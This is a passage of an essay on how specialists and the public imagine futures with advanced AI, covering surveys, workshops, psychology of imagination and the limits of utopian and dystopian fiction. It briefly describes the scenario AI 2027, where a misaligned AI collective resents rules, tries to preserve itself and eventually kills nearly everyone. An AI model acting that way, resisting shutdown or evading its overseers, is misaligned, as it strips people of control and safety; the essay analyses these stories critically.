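The wording probably helped the jobs option. That option included shorter hours and better conditions, while in the other, work would matter less and people had to guess what would replace it. Neither description covered what people in guaranteed jobs would do if AI handled most tasks, so some respondents may have pictured a good present-day job rather than the realistic version, a job that exists only because the law requires it.

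Asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% of respondents in the same round chose free public services, such as healthcare and housing, and 10% chose cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its money, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people, and only 9% wanted government grants or better services. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust their governments to provide them. This is consistent with the 56% who said they distrust their government, but people may also want different things from a global fund than from their own community.

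The Collective Intelligence Project's *People want to expand their democratic agency* summarises the ninth round, which asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in politics. Half wanted an AI that helps them understand community decisions while they decide for themselves. Only 4% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8% wanted another person to. Most (71%) said AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it were more accurate than humans. Yet 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives, so the reluctance to let AI decide isn't only about competence. One widely shared explanation was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected.

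The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that in 2025, 81% of respondents saw AI as a valuable educational tool for children, but 87% feared children would become emotionally dependent on it. A majority (53%) expected AI to improve their community's well-being, but 55% expected it to make good jobs harder to find.

Hohendanner's workshops had 76 participants in 14 groups, 10 of which chose education. Participants in Nigeria, Japan and Germany mainly wanted AI to make something, usually knowledge, accessible to everyone. Nigerian groups stressed affordable tools and better internet connections. Japanese groups worried about leaving people behind, and German groups talked most about regulation. Groups in every country expected some workers to lose out.

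Respondents disagreed more about whom to trust to make AI safe. An international institute run by experts was the most popular choice in Germany (74%) and Japan (70%). In Nigeria, 72% trusted the companies that develop AI, while 55% trusted the institute.

The Royal Academy of Engineering's *What People in Belfast Hope to See From AI* (2024) lists hopes from a public summit in Belfast in March 2024: more time for things that bring joy, greater safety, and global rules in which the public has a say.

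### How different are the specialists' futures?

The clearest contrast is over work. People receive dividends in both *AI 2040* and the Foresight Institute's Tool AI pathway, and in *AI 2040* few Americans still have paid work. Most participants in the eighth Global Dialogue preferred a society with jobs, and they put services well ahead of cash for their own communities. However, nobody asked the scenario writers the same questions, and someone who expects jobs to disappear may still wish they wouldn't. The results do show that a dividend does not provide much of what people say they value in work, such as company and a sense of purpose.

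The public imagines an AI that explains while people decide, which is roughly what the Tool AI pathway describes but far from the end of *AI 2040*, where AIs have the final say over nuclear weapons. People also share the specialists' fear of concentrated power. More than 75% of the 1,200 participants in the 2024 pilot of Global Dialogues would give up significant benefits, including advances in health, to stop a single actor from dominating AI, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *2024* (2024).

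*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) argues more broadly that ordinary people, particularly in the global South, emphasise precaution, fair distribution and local governance, while the people building AI are optimistic and want to move fast. One of the two works it cites for this, by Jasanoff and Kim, dates from 2009 and is about nuclear power.

The newer evidence supports the part about fairness. In the eighth round, 64% said an AI fund should go first to the poorest regions, even if AI hadn't caused their poverty. But the evidence doesn't support the idea that people in poorer countries are especially wary. Sub-Saharan Africans were the most optimistic of any region, and 80% of them thought AI's benefits were likely to reach them. The Nigerians in Hohendanner's workshops were at least as positive about AI as the Germans and Japanese.

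We can't conclude much from what the public left out. Hohendanner's groups talked about classrooms and government offices because the organisers offered those subjects. People may have views on rogue AIs and the ownership of galaxies even if neither came up.

### Who takes part, and who steers?

Fifty-four of Hohendanner's 76 participants had a bachelor's degree. The organisers advertised through local communities, then selected from the volunteers to balance gender, age and knowledge of AI. They acknowledge that the sample was rather educated, and they don't claim that it represents any country. Other workshops were smaller. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (2026) draws on three, with 8, 6 and 43 people, and the largest was mainly for officials, AI experts, companies and non-profits. Rising Flame's *Imagining AI Futures for the Public Good* (2026) describes a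 workshop of 20 civil society leaders in Goa in April 2026. Their views are no substitute for those of the communities they work with, even if they know those communities' needs very well.

Global Dialogues reaches many more people, but it recruits them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In recent rounds, 67% of participants were under 35. The organisers say it is not a nationally representative poll. They also say their pilot cost 10 to 100 times less than traditional methods, such as in-person deliberative polls at $1–2 million each.

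The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) calls the project's dialogues the "world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI, but some of its figures don't match the project's own index for that year. It reports six dialogues and over 10,000 participants in 2025, while the index reports seven rounds and just over 6,000 people. *Democracy and AI* also says that 58% thought AI could make better decisions than their local representatives. In the index, 58% is the share who trust chatbots more than elected representatives, and only 37% thought AI would decide better.

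Organisers can also influence the answers. All 14 of Hohendanner's groups included AI in their desirable future, which the researchers found noteworthy because the groups were free to leave it out. But every what-if question assumed AI was already established, and a group that has spent hours working out the consequences of AI learning companions is unlikely to then imagine a future without them. The risk cards pushed groups in the other direction, since the researchers meant them to balance overly optimistic stories about AI.

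Their main safeguard against bias was to give every facilitator two hours of training and a detailed guide. Afterwards, participants scored the group's results between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5 for how well they reflected their own views.

Miller's facilitators were told to steer people away from dystopias because, in Miller's view, collapse is too easy to invent and people discuss their assumptions less when they imagine it. This makes sense in a laboratory meant to reveal assumptions, but it means that cheerful snapshots from one are not evidence that people feel cheerful about the future.

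The futures are also close to the present. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that asked for a desirable world ten years ahead, and Hohendanner's what-if questions gave no date. Miller recommends choosing a year distant enough that people stop worrying about being right. Even then, people who have just tried a 2024 chatbot will probably imagine a better chatbot. The eighth Global Dialogue went further by assuming that AI does most tasks, but participants chose between two short descriptions instead of imagining a world themselves. A small majority wanted guaranteed jobs, but we don't know what they thought those jobs would be.

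### Does anyone act on the answers?

Public exercises often have no formal way to influence decisions. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a "Citizens' Track" to bring public deliberation into the United Nations' talks on AI. The Social Science Research Council's website carries a call for the leaders of AI governance to create "docking points", where they would commit to considering evidence from public deliberations around the world.

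The Collective Intelligence Project replies that its findings are already influential. It says that Meta, the AI company Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used them to test assumptions and decide what to evaluate, and that governments used them in advisory reports and plans for buying AI. Its review doesn't include an example of a specific decision that the findings changed.

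Agnew, the project's research director, describes a more direct route, which is to turn the public's answers into tests for AI models. One test checks whether a model can predict how people from a particular group would answer a question. In October 2026 the Collective Intelligence Project published lessons from a test about free expression that it had built with input from 2,200 people in the United States, Britain and India. An AI company can run such a test before it releases a model, whereas acting on a preference for guaranteed jobs would take a law and a government willing to fund them.

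## Why do imagined futures resemble the present?

Specialists who spend months on a scenario keep a surprising amount of the present in it, much as people who have just tried a chatbot may well imagine a better chatbot. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and that November Americans elect a president as usual, after primaries, town halls and opinion polls. In the race ending, the Dow Jones still exists and passes one million less than a year before the AIs kill nearly everyone.

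Imagined futures may resemble the present for at least four reasons. People build new ideas from familiar examples, underestimate how much they themselves will change, think about distant times in abstract and idealistic terms, and want stories to have characters whose motives they recognise. The evidence is good for the first reason and weaker for the others.

### Aliens with eyes and legs

In 1994, the psychologist Thomas Ward asked college students to imagine and draw animals from another planet. Most of the animals had eyes, legs and matching left and right sides. Ward called this "structured imagination". He and a colleague later told participants to make their creatures wildly different from Earth animals, and got similar results. In *Creative Cognition*, Birdsell gave people a prompt much like Ward's and also found that they relied on what they already knew.

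The usual explanation is that people imagine a creature by altering a particular animal, such as a dog or an insect, and whatever they don't think to alter stays the same. In a later experiment, participants gave aliens a more human form if the instructions said that the aliens were intelligent, were emotionally complex or had opposable thumbs, all traits that people consider central to being human. Similarly, an author who starts with the idea that an AI is intelligent may end up giving it rivals, ambitions and a career.

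The Dow Jones in *AI 2027* looks like a case of structured imagination. To show how well things are going in 2029, the scenario puts the index at about 25 times its level at publication. This may be partly a joke, but it takes a familiar sign of prosperity and changes only its size, much as someone inventing an alien might still give it eyes. Early investors in the robot economy have become trillionaires, so owning things evidently still matters, but the story doesn't explain why AIs that could overpower everyone continue to respect ownership.

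A familiar feature isn't necessarily a mistake, though. A biologist might also give an alien eyes, reasoning that eyes have evolved independently many times on Earth. Ward's experiments show where ideas come from but can't show which ones are wrong.

### The end of history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In the main experiment, 7,519 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire about themselves, then did so again either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared the change 18-year-olds predicted with the change 28-year-olds remembered, and so on for older ages, so that both covered the same decade of life. Across the age range, people expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing. The same was true of values,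 and of preferences such as a favourite food or best friend.

*"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013) objected that the research relied on people's memories of themselves and lacked data on actual change. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this with a separate survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely each pair of questionnaires agreed, with higher scores meaning less change. Actual change gave a score of 0.52, remembered change 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. So people seem to remember past change about accurately but predict too little future change. But the survey used different people and a different questionnaire from the original research, and it didn't cover values or preferences.

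The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a statistical objection, which Berreby described on the website Big Think. Suppose each of five preferences has a 30% chance of changing within ten years. The best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so a sensible person answers "no change" five times. Yet the chance that at least one will change is 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), so the same person can still expect some change overall. This is a good objection to the study of preferences, but it doesn't explain why Quoidbach and colleagues found the same gap among another 1,163 people, whom they asked only how much they had changed or would change "as a person".

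Ellenberg's point also means that an unbiased author can write a future that is too familiar. Suppose a scenario set in 2045 mentions twenty present-day institutions, and each has a 70% chance of surviving until then. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each will keep all twenty. But on average six would disappear, and if their fates are independent, the chance that all twenty survive is less than 0.1%.

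The illusion may not apply to whole societies. The social psychologist Leaf Van Boven, commenting on the research in SciTechDaily, noted that people don't hold this belief about others. It is therefore more relevant to what people think they will want than to how they imagine the world. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people in 2029 have a superintelligent adviser on their phones, but Manhattan penthouses are still a prize. The supply of penthouses is fixed, but the desire for them is a preference from 2025. *AI 2027* acknowledges in a footnote that this way of life won't last and that much more dramatic changes will probably follow by 2035.

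This matters most when people choose a future to aim for. In another study, Quoidbach and colleagues asked some people what they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years, and others what they would pay to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago play within the next week. The results suggested that people pay too much for future chances to enjoy what they like now. Anyone who uses the preferences of 2026 to write permanent rules for dividing up the galaxies could make the same mistake on a much larger scale.

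### Distance and idealism

According to the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory, people think more abstractly about events that are further away in time or space, less likely, or happening to people less close to them. For example, someone might think about love when their wedding is a year away, but about who sits next to whom the day before.

Robin Hanson, who wrote *The Age of Em*, has applied this theory to the future. His *Near-Far Summary* argues that thinking about one kind of distance brings the others to mind, and that people are more idealistic, deluded and hypocritical when they think about distant things. Elsewhere he suggests that people who picture a distant future will be too confident, rely on broad theories and trends, set the main events in space, and tend to expect a conflict with a united, alien enemy who opposes everything they value.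 On this account, an imagined distant future resembles the present more in its morals than in its details, because writers fill the gaps with the ideals of their own time.

*AI 2027* becomes less specific in its slowdown ending. For September 2027, it gives the number of copies of the leading AI, how fast they think and how many months China is behind. By 2030 in the slowdown ending, AIs are reflecting on the meaning of existence and shaping the values that civilisation will take to the stars, and a new age begins that is "unimaginably amazing in almost every way but more familiar in some". A simpler explanation is that 2030 was harder to forecast. *AI 2027* says its forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than after it.

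The theory also did poorly in a large replication. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 11,775 people from 27 countries and regions. For distance in time, the original study had found an effect of 0.92 standard deviations, and the new one found 0.08. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.92 means that someone thinking about the distant future has about a 74% chance of being more abstract than someone thinking about the near future, while an effect of 0.08 means a 52% chance. The new study found no larger effects for distance in space or for likelihood. Separate experiments on whether distance makes moral judgements stronger have had conflicting results.

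*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary, disputes this failed replication. It argues that the replication included many inattentive participants, used poor translations and varied distance in weak or confusing ways. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that do find an effect of time, so the effect may be real. But an effect that disappears so easily in an experiment is unlikely to explain much about how people write about 2040.

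According to the commentary, abstract thinking about distant things would also make sense because general features change less with distance than details do. "Parents will worry about their children" is a much safer claim about 2045 than any claim about schools, so a vague ending can be a sign of good judgement.

### Good stories and fictional evidence

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that people judge which futures are realistic partly by the films and novels they know. If so, they would overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly dying out with no warning and nothing to replace it, because that would be no fun to watch, but it may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. Bostrom called this tendency the "good-story bias" and recommended giving more credence to boring possibilities.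 He offered it as a hypothesis, without testing it experimentally, and warned that research on risk perception was "rather messy".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that even a careful science fiction writer isn't making a forecast, because a story can't include probabilities. To demonstrate, he wrote a scene whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%.

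Yudkowsky also objected to starting a discussion with a film. He compares the idea that AIs will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, to a claim that needs 100 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The idea is so specific that about 98 of those bits are needed just to make it worth considering, and someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that evidence. He says people who mention *The Terminator* don't believe it, but they treat it as something that happened on another planet and might happen here.

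Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. In an argument about brain implants, someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had them but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that they were discussing a person who didn't exist. They could conclude only that Vinge had chosen to depict him that way. Similarly, readers of *AI 2027* can learn only that five authors thought a misaligned AI would wait patiently in its data centre, and then examine their reasons.

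Stories resemble the present partly because readers need to understand the characters. Agent-4, the misaligned AI in *AI 2027*, consists of 300,000 copies, but the text treats it as one character that likes succeeding at tasks and resents rules as an ambitious chief executive might. *AI 2027* defends this in a footnote, arguing that the copies are much more alike than the members of any human organisation and have far fewer factions. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, though the collective tries to preserve itself.

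This is a serious argument, but another footnote makes it harder to accept. The authors estimate that the collective of Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, goes through about a century of history in the first half of 2028, which they note is long enough for institutions to rise and fall and new ideologies to spread. Yet the collective never splits. They could reply that Agent-4 built Agent-5 around a single goal so that it would stay loyal, but a single loyal villain is also much easier to write and read about than a century of politics among AIs.

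### When is the familiar justified?

Imagined futures resemble the present partly because many things last. Someone from 1800 would recognise American presidential elections and stock exchanges today, despite the Industrial Revolution. The United States held its 1864 presidential election on schedule during the Civil War. Human bodies have changed even less, and everyone who will be 15 or older at the end of 2040 is already alive and will carry their habits and loyalties forward. Keeping familiar things in a scenario is also practical, because a reader who recognises nothing in it can't judge it.

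Institutions often keep their names while nearly everything else about them changes. The Dow Jones began in 1896, and none of its original twelve companies is still in it. The United States held a presidential election in 1800, when most American adults couldn't vote. A scenario that correctly predicts there will still be a president in 2045 could be wrong about what the president can do.

To tell whether a scenario keeps a familiar feature of the present for a good reason or by default, readers can ask whether the author can name the force that preserves it, and whether that force would still work after everything else in the scenario has changed. For example, workers' ability to strike helps preserve their wages today, but it can't do so in a world that no longer needs workers.

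| What stays the same | What preserves it in the scenario | Does this still work? |
|---|---|---|
| A fair election in 2028, in *AI 2027* | Idealism on the ruling committee, and fear of how Congress, the courts and the public would react | Probably in 2028, less clearly in 2032 |
| The Dow Jones in 2029, in *AI 2027* | Nothing that the authors name | Can't be judged |
| Office jobs around 2030, in *A History of the Future* | Firing people causes trouble, and companies are profitable anyway | Yes, while profits last |
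| Property rights in space, in *AI 2040* | Aligned AIs respect them | Only if alignment has succeeded |

The election is carefully thought out, although it looks like the most naive continuity of the four. The reason for it is that fear of the public's reaction restrains the committee. But the government in the story secretly instructs its public AI to improve people's feelings about AI, and within a few years that AI's skill at public relations quiets much of the dissent. Fear of the public's reaction would then restrain the committee much less.

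An author can invent a force for almost anything, so passing the test shows only that the author has considered the question. The test can also favour strangeness unless authors apply it to changes as well as continuities. An author whose scenario has no marriage by 2040, for example, should be able to name what ended it. Nobody has established that continuities with a named force last longer than others, but researchers could check this with old forecasts. Readers who don't know how a forecast turned out could mark which continuities it explained, and researchers could then compare what share of the explained and unexplained ones lasted.

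### What could authors do about it?

Telling people to be more original doesn't seem to help much, judging by the participants who were asked for wildly different aliens. A more promising approach is to start from general requirements. Most people in these experiments began with a specific example, but the minority who worked from more abstract information produced more original ideas. An author could therefore ask how a society with superintelligence would settle disputes over power before asking what the president would do. This is only a correlation, and people who are already original may prefer to think abstractly. Original ideas can also be less accurate than conventional ones.

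Changing one assumption at a time, as in GPU World's contest, makes it easier to trace what each change does. But it does little to make imagined futures less familiar, because it keeps everything else the same by design, and people already tend to imagine new things by altering one part and leaving the rest alone. The author also has to work out the consequences. If AI does all office work, offices empty, rents in city centres fall, and cities that depend on property taxes need another source of money. Working this out takes much more effort than changing the assumption, and no experiment has shown that it makes scenarios more accurate.

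Another untested remedy is to estimate how strange the present would look to someone from 1800. An author could list twenty facts about life then and count how many are still true. Elections and stock exchanges still exist, but most people no longer farm, and far fewer children die before the age of five. If AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade, as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic has predicted, a scenario covering that decade should probably contain a similar mixture of continuity and change. The count depends heavily on which facts the author chooses. Hindsight also distorts the estimate, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The present would therefore have seemed stranger in 1800 than it seems to someone doing the exercise now.

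Authors could address Ellenberg's problem with dice. They would give each familiar institution a chance of disappearing, roll for each one, and write about the resulting world. The rule of thumb about long shots in Intelligence Rising has a similar purpose. Some combinations would make no sense and require another roll, but the scenario wouldn't keep all twenty institutions just because each was likely to survive.

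Outsiders might notice what an author takes for granted. Van Boven's comment gives some indirect support for this, because if people don't expect others to stay the same, an outsider may be a better judge of how much an author's wishes will change. But outsiders can also make a scenario more conventional, as Michael Vassar's adviser did in the 2022 contest. It may be safer to have outsiders only mark every familiar thing in a draft and ask the author why it is still there.

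## Why are good AI futures harder to write than bad ones?

Just as Ward's students based their aliens on animals they knew, people base bad AI futures on films they know, and they have far fewer models for good ones. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT came out and half after, and asked each to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely. For the bad one, many just named *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* and expected the interviewer to understand. The students' good futures were mostly brief and vague, or close to the present, with robots that cook and wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap".

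### Do dystopias really dominate?

AI characters in films have been villains roughly half the time for seventy years, according to Stat Significant's *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, which used a model to classify more than 24,000 plot summaries from Wikipedia. Boyd, in *What 100 Years of Movies Say About the Probability of AI Doom*, sorted 157 films by how they end. In 81 the AI becomes dangerous but somebody stops it, in 56 it causes no catastrophe, and it wins in only 20 (13%). Boyd's figures are rough, since this is an enthusiast's count and the article elsewhere gives the number of films as 61.

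But neither count measures how many films show a good future. Boyd's harmless group includes *Blade Runner* and *WALL-E*, and few people would want to live in either film's world. Heroes who switch off a dangerous AI usually just return to the world they had before. Films in which AI has made society much better could be very rare even if half of all film AIs are friendly.

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Cave and Dihal (2019) surveyed 300 works and sorted their findings into four hopes, each paired with a fear. The difference between a hope and its fear is mainly control. For example, the hope for ease becomes a fear of obsolescence when machines push people out of work they didn't choose to leave. The scheme can't show whether hopes or fears are more common, because it has four of each by design.

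In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then described all eight to a representative sample of 1,078 members of the British public. Respondents who had heard of AI rated each idea from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). In the table, scores of 8 to 10 count as excited and scores of 1 to 3 as worried.

| Hope | Excited | Worried | Paired fear | Excited | Worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets us live forever | 25% | 21% | Inhumanity: we become more machine than human | 8% | 38% |
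| Ease: computers do more tasks for us | 29% | 13% | Obsolescence: machines replace us in jobs and relationships | 8% | 51% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | Alienation: we prefer AI to people | 8% | 51% |
| Dominance: smarter weapons make our army stronger | 17% | 34% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than us | 7% | 45% |

### Conflict, attention and disagreement

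The usual explanation for dark stories is that plots need conflict. Kanta Dihal, quoted in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, points out that if Isaac Asimov's laws for keeping robots safe worked perfectly, there would be no story. But film-makers leave out dull bad futures as well as dull good ones. Clarke (2024), in *In film, depictions of death by robot are everywhere*, notes that they love killer robots but ignore people who lose their jobs to software in middle age, because redundancy is depressing in too ordinary a way.

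People also dislike descriptions of utopia that have no plot, so a story's need for conflict can't be the whole explanation. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, collected short descriptions of ideal societies, wrote some of his own and asked several hundred people to rate them. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none averaged as high as 4 out of 5. People might still be willing to move to these societies, since they might rate the present even lower, but the ratings suggest that the trouble starts before anyone tries to write a story.

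Another explanation is that bad news holds people's attention better than good news. If so, the fears in the British survey should be much better known than the hopes, but the difference was small. On average, 33% of respondents had heard of each fear and 29.5% of each hope, and the hope of ease (53%) was almost as familiar as the fear of obsolescence (55%). The fears did provoke stronger reactions. Two of them worried 51% of respondents, whereas the most popular hope excited only 29%.

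The survey better supports the idea that people disagree more about what is good than about what is bad. No more than 8% of respondents found any one fear exciting, but living forever excited 25% and worried 21%, and two of the four "hopes" worried more people than they excited. An author can therefore predict how nearly every reader will feel about an uprising, but will lose a large share of readers by writing about immortality, even if the story is good.

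Karnofsky's ratings also support this. In the highest-rated description, people could do whatever they wanted as long as they left others alone. One built around the government got very low ratings, although most of the respondents were on the political left. The popular description works because it doesn't specify how anyone lives, so each reader can imagine a different life.

### Orwell's toothache

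George Orwell argued that good futures are hard to write because people can describe happiness only by contrast. In a 1943 essay for the British weekly *Tribune*, signed "John Freeman", he gave the example of the poor Cratchit family in Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat. Without the hunger, the dinner would mean little. Orwell wrote that utopian writers resemble a man with toothache who "thinks happiness consists in not having toothache". They take a relief that was valuable because it was temporary and imagine it lasting forever.

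This explains why utopias date so quickly. When most people were poor and overworked, they described heaven as a place of endless rest, paved with gold. In the same way, people who are tired of work imagine an AI future in which nobody has to work. The same point suggests setting a hopeful story while people still remember life before the change. In *AI 2040*, Americans who lost their jobs in the 2030s can compare their new life with the old one, but a child born in 2040 will have nothing to compare it with.

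Orwell's argument, however, is about describing a good world and has little bearing on whether that world is worth having. Someone whose toothache has gone doesn't spend the day rejoicing but would still refuse to have it back. Orwell concluded that socialists should aim for human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, and shouldn't try to predict the result in detail.

Karnofsky says utopias sound homogeneous and alien as well as dull. They sound homogeneous because any specific way of life appeals to only a small part of the population, and alien because a new world lacks many things that readers value but can't name. An author can avoid both problems by keeping the description abstract, as the popular entry in the survey did, but then readers can't picture the world.

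Yudkowsky treats strangeness in an imagined future as a good sign. In *Eutopia is Scary*, he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. A future that improves on ours by as much should affect us the same way, so a utopia that comforts its author is probably too close to the author's current opinions.

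Yudkowsky tried to write a better world by adding every idea that offended him but seemed arguably good. One idea was that talking about science in public would be as rude as giving away the end of a film, because it would spoil the pleasure of discovery for others. He ended up half persuaded, but he also warned that most frightening changes are simply bad. Looking for offensive ideas can therefore help an author find material, but a contest judge can't tell from their own discomfort whether an entry's world is better or worse than ours.

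### One woman's day

Suppose a scenario for 2045 includes this sentence: "Almost nobody is lonely, because a free AI service notices when people are becoming isolated and finds them company." Few readers would object, even if it added that the share of lonely people had fallen from 20% to 1%. Here is the same service on an ordinary Tuesday.

Ruth is 71, and her husband died in the spring. At nine a neighbour rings the bell with a spare loaf of bread. At eleven a stranger in the library asks her about the novel she has just finished. She has lunch with three people who like her jokes, and at four her son calls, as he has every Tuesday since the funeral. In the evening she remembers that last month her phone suggested taking soup to a man in the next street, and that she told him she had made too much. She thinks about the loaf. She would like to spend Wednesday alone, but if she tries, somebody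 will come.

The service works exactly as the scenario promised, but the statistic only measures whether Ruth has company, and she wants to know why the company came. Karnofsky had a similar experience with a summary of *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a planned community. Four hours of work a day, a free choice of jobs and plenty of time for tennis all sounded like improvements to him, until he pictured himself there, surrounded by fake smiles and wondering what the point of the tennis was.

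An author can try to fix the problems in Ruth's day. If the story lets people switch the service off, some will do so and become lonely, and the 1% figure will rise. If neighbours have to admit that an AI sent them, their visits will feel like a duty. Either change makes the world less perfect but more believable. Ruth's day is also only one person's experience, and the same service might give a wonderful day to a fifteen-year-old who has never had a friend. The 2022 worldbuilding contest asked each team for two accounts of a single day, which is too few to show whether a society is good but enough to expose a feature that nobody had imagined living with.

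### How the better attempts do it

Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are the usual example of a utopia that readers would like to live in. The Culture is a galactic society without money or poverty, run mostly by benevolent superintelligent machines called Minds. Karnofsky observes that most of the action takes place where the Culture meets hostile civilisations. In *The Player of Games*, a champion game player, bored at home, travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a game. *Consider Phlebas* mostly follows a man who fights the Culture because he distrusts its machines.

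Setting stories largely outside the Culture supplies conflict without spoiling the utopia, and it lets a character share the reader's doubts. But readers spend much of their time in worse places and see less of how people in the Culture fill an ordinary week. The approach also requires a society outside the utopia. A post-AGI Earth with rival powers could provide one, but a story set under a single world government, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, would need antagonists from space.

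Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines how dull life inside a utopia could be. The book consists mainly of lectures to students about a "solved world", in which technology can do everything that people would otherwise have to do. In such a world, losing paid work is a smaller problem than losing the point of much leisure. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug has the same effect, or to shop if an AI is better at picking what they would like.

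Bostrom answers that much would be left, including pleasure, rich experience, activities people do for their own sake and goals they set themselves. A marathon runner gains nothing by taking a taxi to the finish. Other people can also provide a purpose, because a friend who wants you to visit can't get that from a machine. This is a good reply to the charge that such a life would be empty, but it argues for that life more than it depicts it, so a reader can accept the reply and still not want to live that way. Ruth's neighbours also show how easily a helpful AI could damage the purposes that are supposed to remain.

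Protopian stories, like those the Protopian Prize asked for, don't depict perfect worlds, so their characters still have problems to solve. But small improvements don't excite people much. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky arranges good futures from conservative to radical, and the conservative ones avoid the usual faults but are also the least inspiring. Gradual improvement may also be hard to reconcile with AGI, which in many scenarios changes everything within a few years.

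### Do dark stories do harm?

Sponsors of optimistic prizes, such as Peter Diamandis of the Future Vision XPRIZE, argue that frightening films leave people with no future to look forward to. The imagination gap fits that argument. So does Vicsek and Pinter's study, in which 50 of 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them.

Most of the students, however, did not believe what they had seen. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The rest saw some truth in it that film-makers had exaggerated. A few had become more positive about AI because the films seemed so unfair to it. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may dismiss a real risk because it sounds like a film. Many students also placed the worst outcomes 100 or 200 years away, too far off to seem urgent. On this evidence,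 dark stories may neither warn people effectively nor make them especially afraid.

Surveys don't show that science fiction turns people against technology either. *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets*, Brewer and Cuddy's survey of 1,015 Americans, found that those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of uploading human minds to computers. A small preliminary study, *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes*, found that people who had seen more robot films liked robots more. People who already like technology probably choose such films, so these results can't show how the films affect viewers.

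An experiment can test a film's effect on viewers because the researchers choose the film. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed 29 people *Robot and Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and the robot that looks after him, and 27 others a film without a robot. Those who saw *Robot and Frank* had a clearer idea of what humanlike robots are. People with a clearer idea tended to feel more connected to such robots, and those who felt more connected tended to be more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later. The sample was small and mostly young women, and the links from a clearer idea to connection and willingness are only correlations. The film's robot is also friendly, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hostile robots like the one in *The Terminator*.

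The best evidence on the effects of dark fiction comes from studies of stories about bad governments. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction, including *The Hunger Games*. Dystopian fiction made people more likely to think that radical political acts, even violent ones, could be justified, but an ordinary action film had no such effect. Whether this effect is harmful or a useful warning depends on the government. The finding counts against the idea that dystopias simply make people give up.

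Stories about a reader's own life may have more influence than stories about strangers. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to write about their own lives under some future policy. This shifted their attitudes on satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading an expert's story did, but their attitudes on science funding by only 0.16 more. Changing behaviour is harder. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested emotional, personalised letters about climate change on parents and found that the letters increased empathy but did not consistently change behaviour. Neither experiment used stories about AI, so it is not yet known how much a hopeful or frightening AI story would change what people do about AI.

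### When a sponsor pays for hope

The experiment with *Robot and Frank* should encourage anyone who commissions hopeful films, but one of its main measures was willingness to buy or use a robot, which an advertiser would also want to increase. When companies that sell AI pay for optimistic films about it, a film can serve their interests without helping anyone decide which future to aim for.

Vicsek and Pinter want more positive visions, but not ones whose enthusiasm for technology hides inequality. They prefer what the literary scholar Tom Moylan calls "critical utopias", which describe a better social order but also show its faults. A critical utopia set in Ruth's town would continue past the loaf of bread, where an advertisement would stop, and into the evening. It might address who owns the service and what other information it has about her.

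Cheerful films could also fail to achieve their own aims. In the British survey, 62% of respondents felt unable to influence how AI develops, and many of them blamed companies or the government. A film in which technology arrives and makes everyone happy shows those viewers nothing they could do. Orwell thought that some people disliked H. G. Wells's clean, sensible utopias so much that avoiding such a world had become a political motive, which he counted among the sources of fascism. That is a large claim to make in a short essay, and no experiment has tested whether sponsored optimism about AI provokes a similar reaction.

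## What recurs across published post-AGI worlds, and what is missing?

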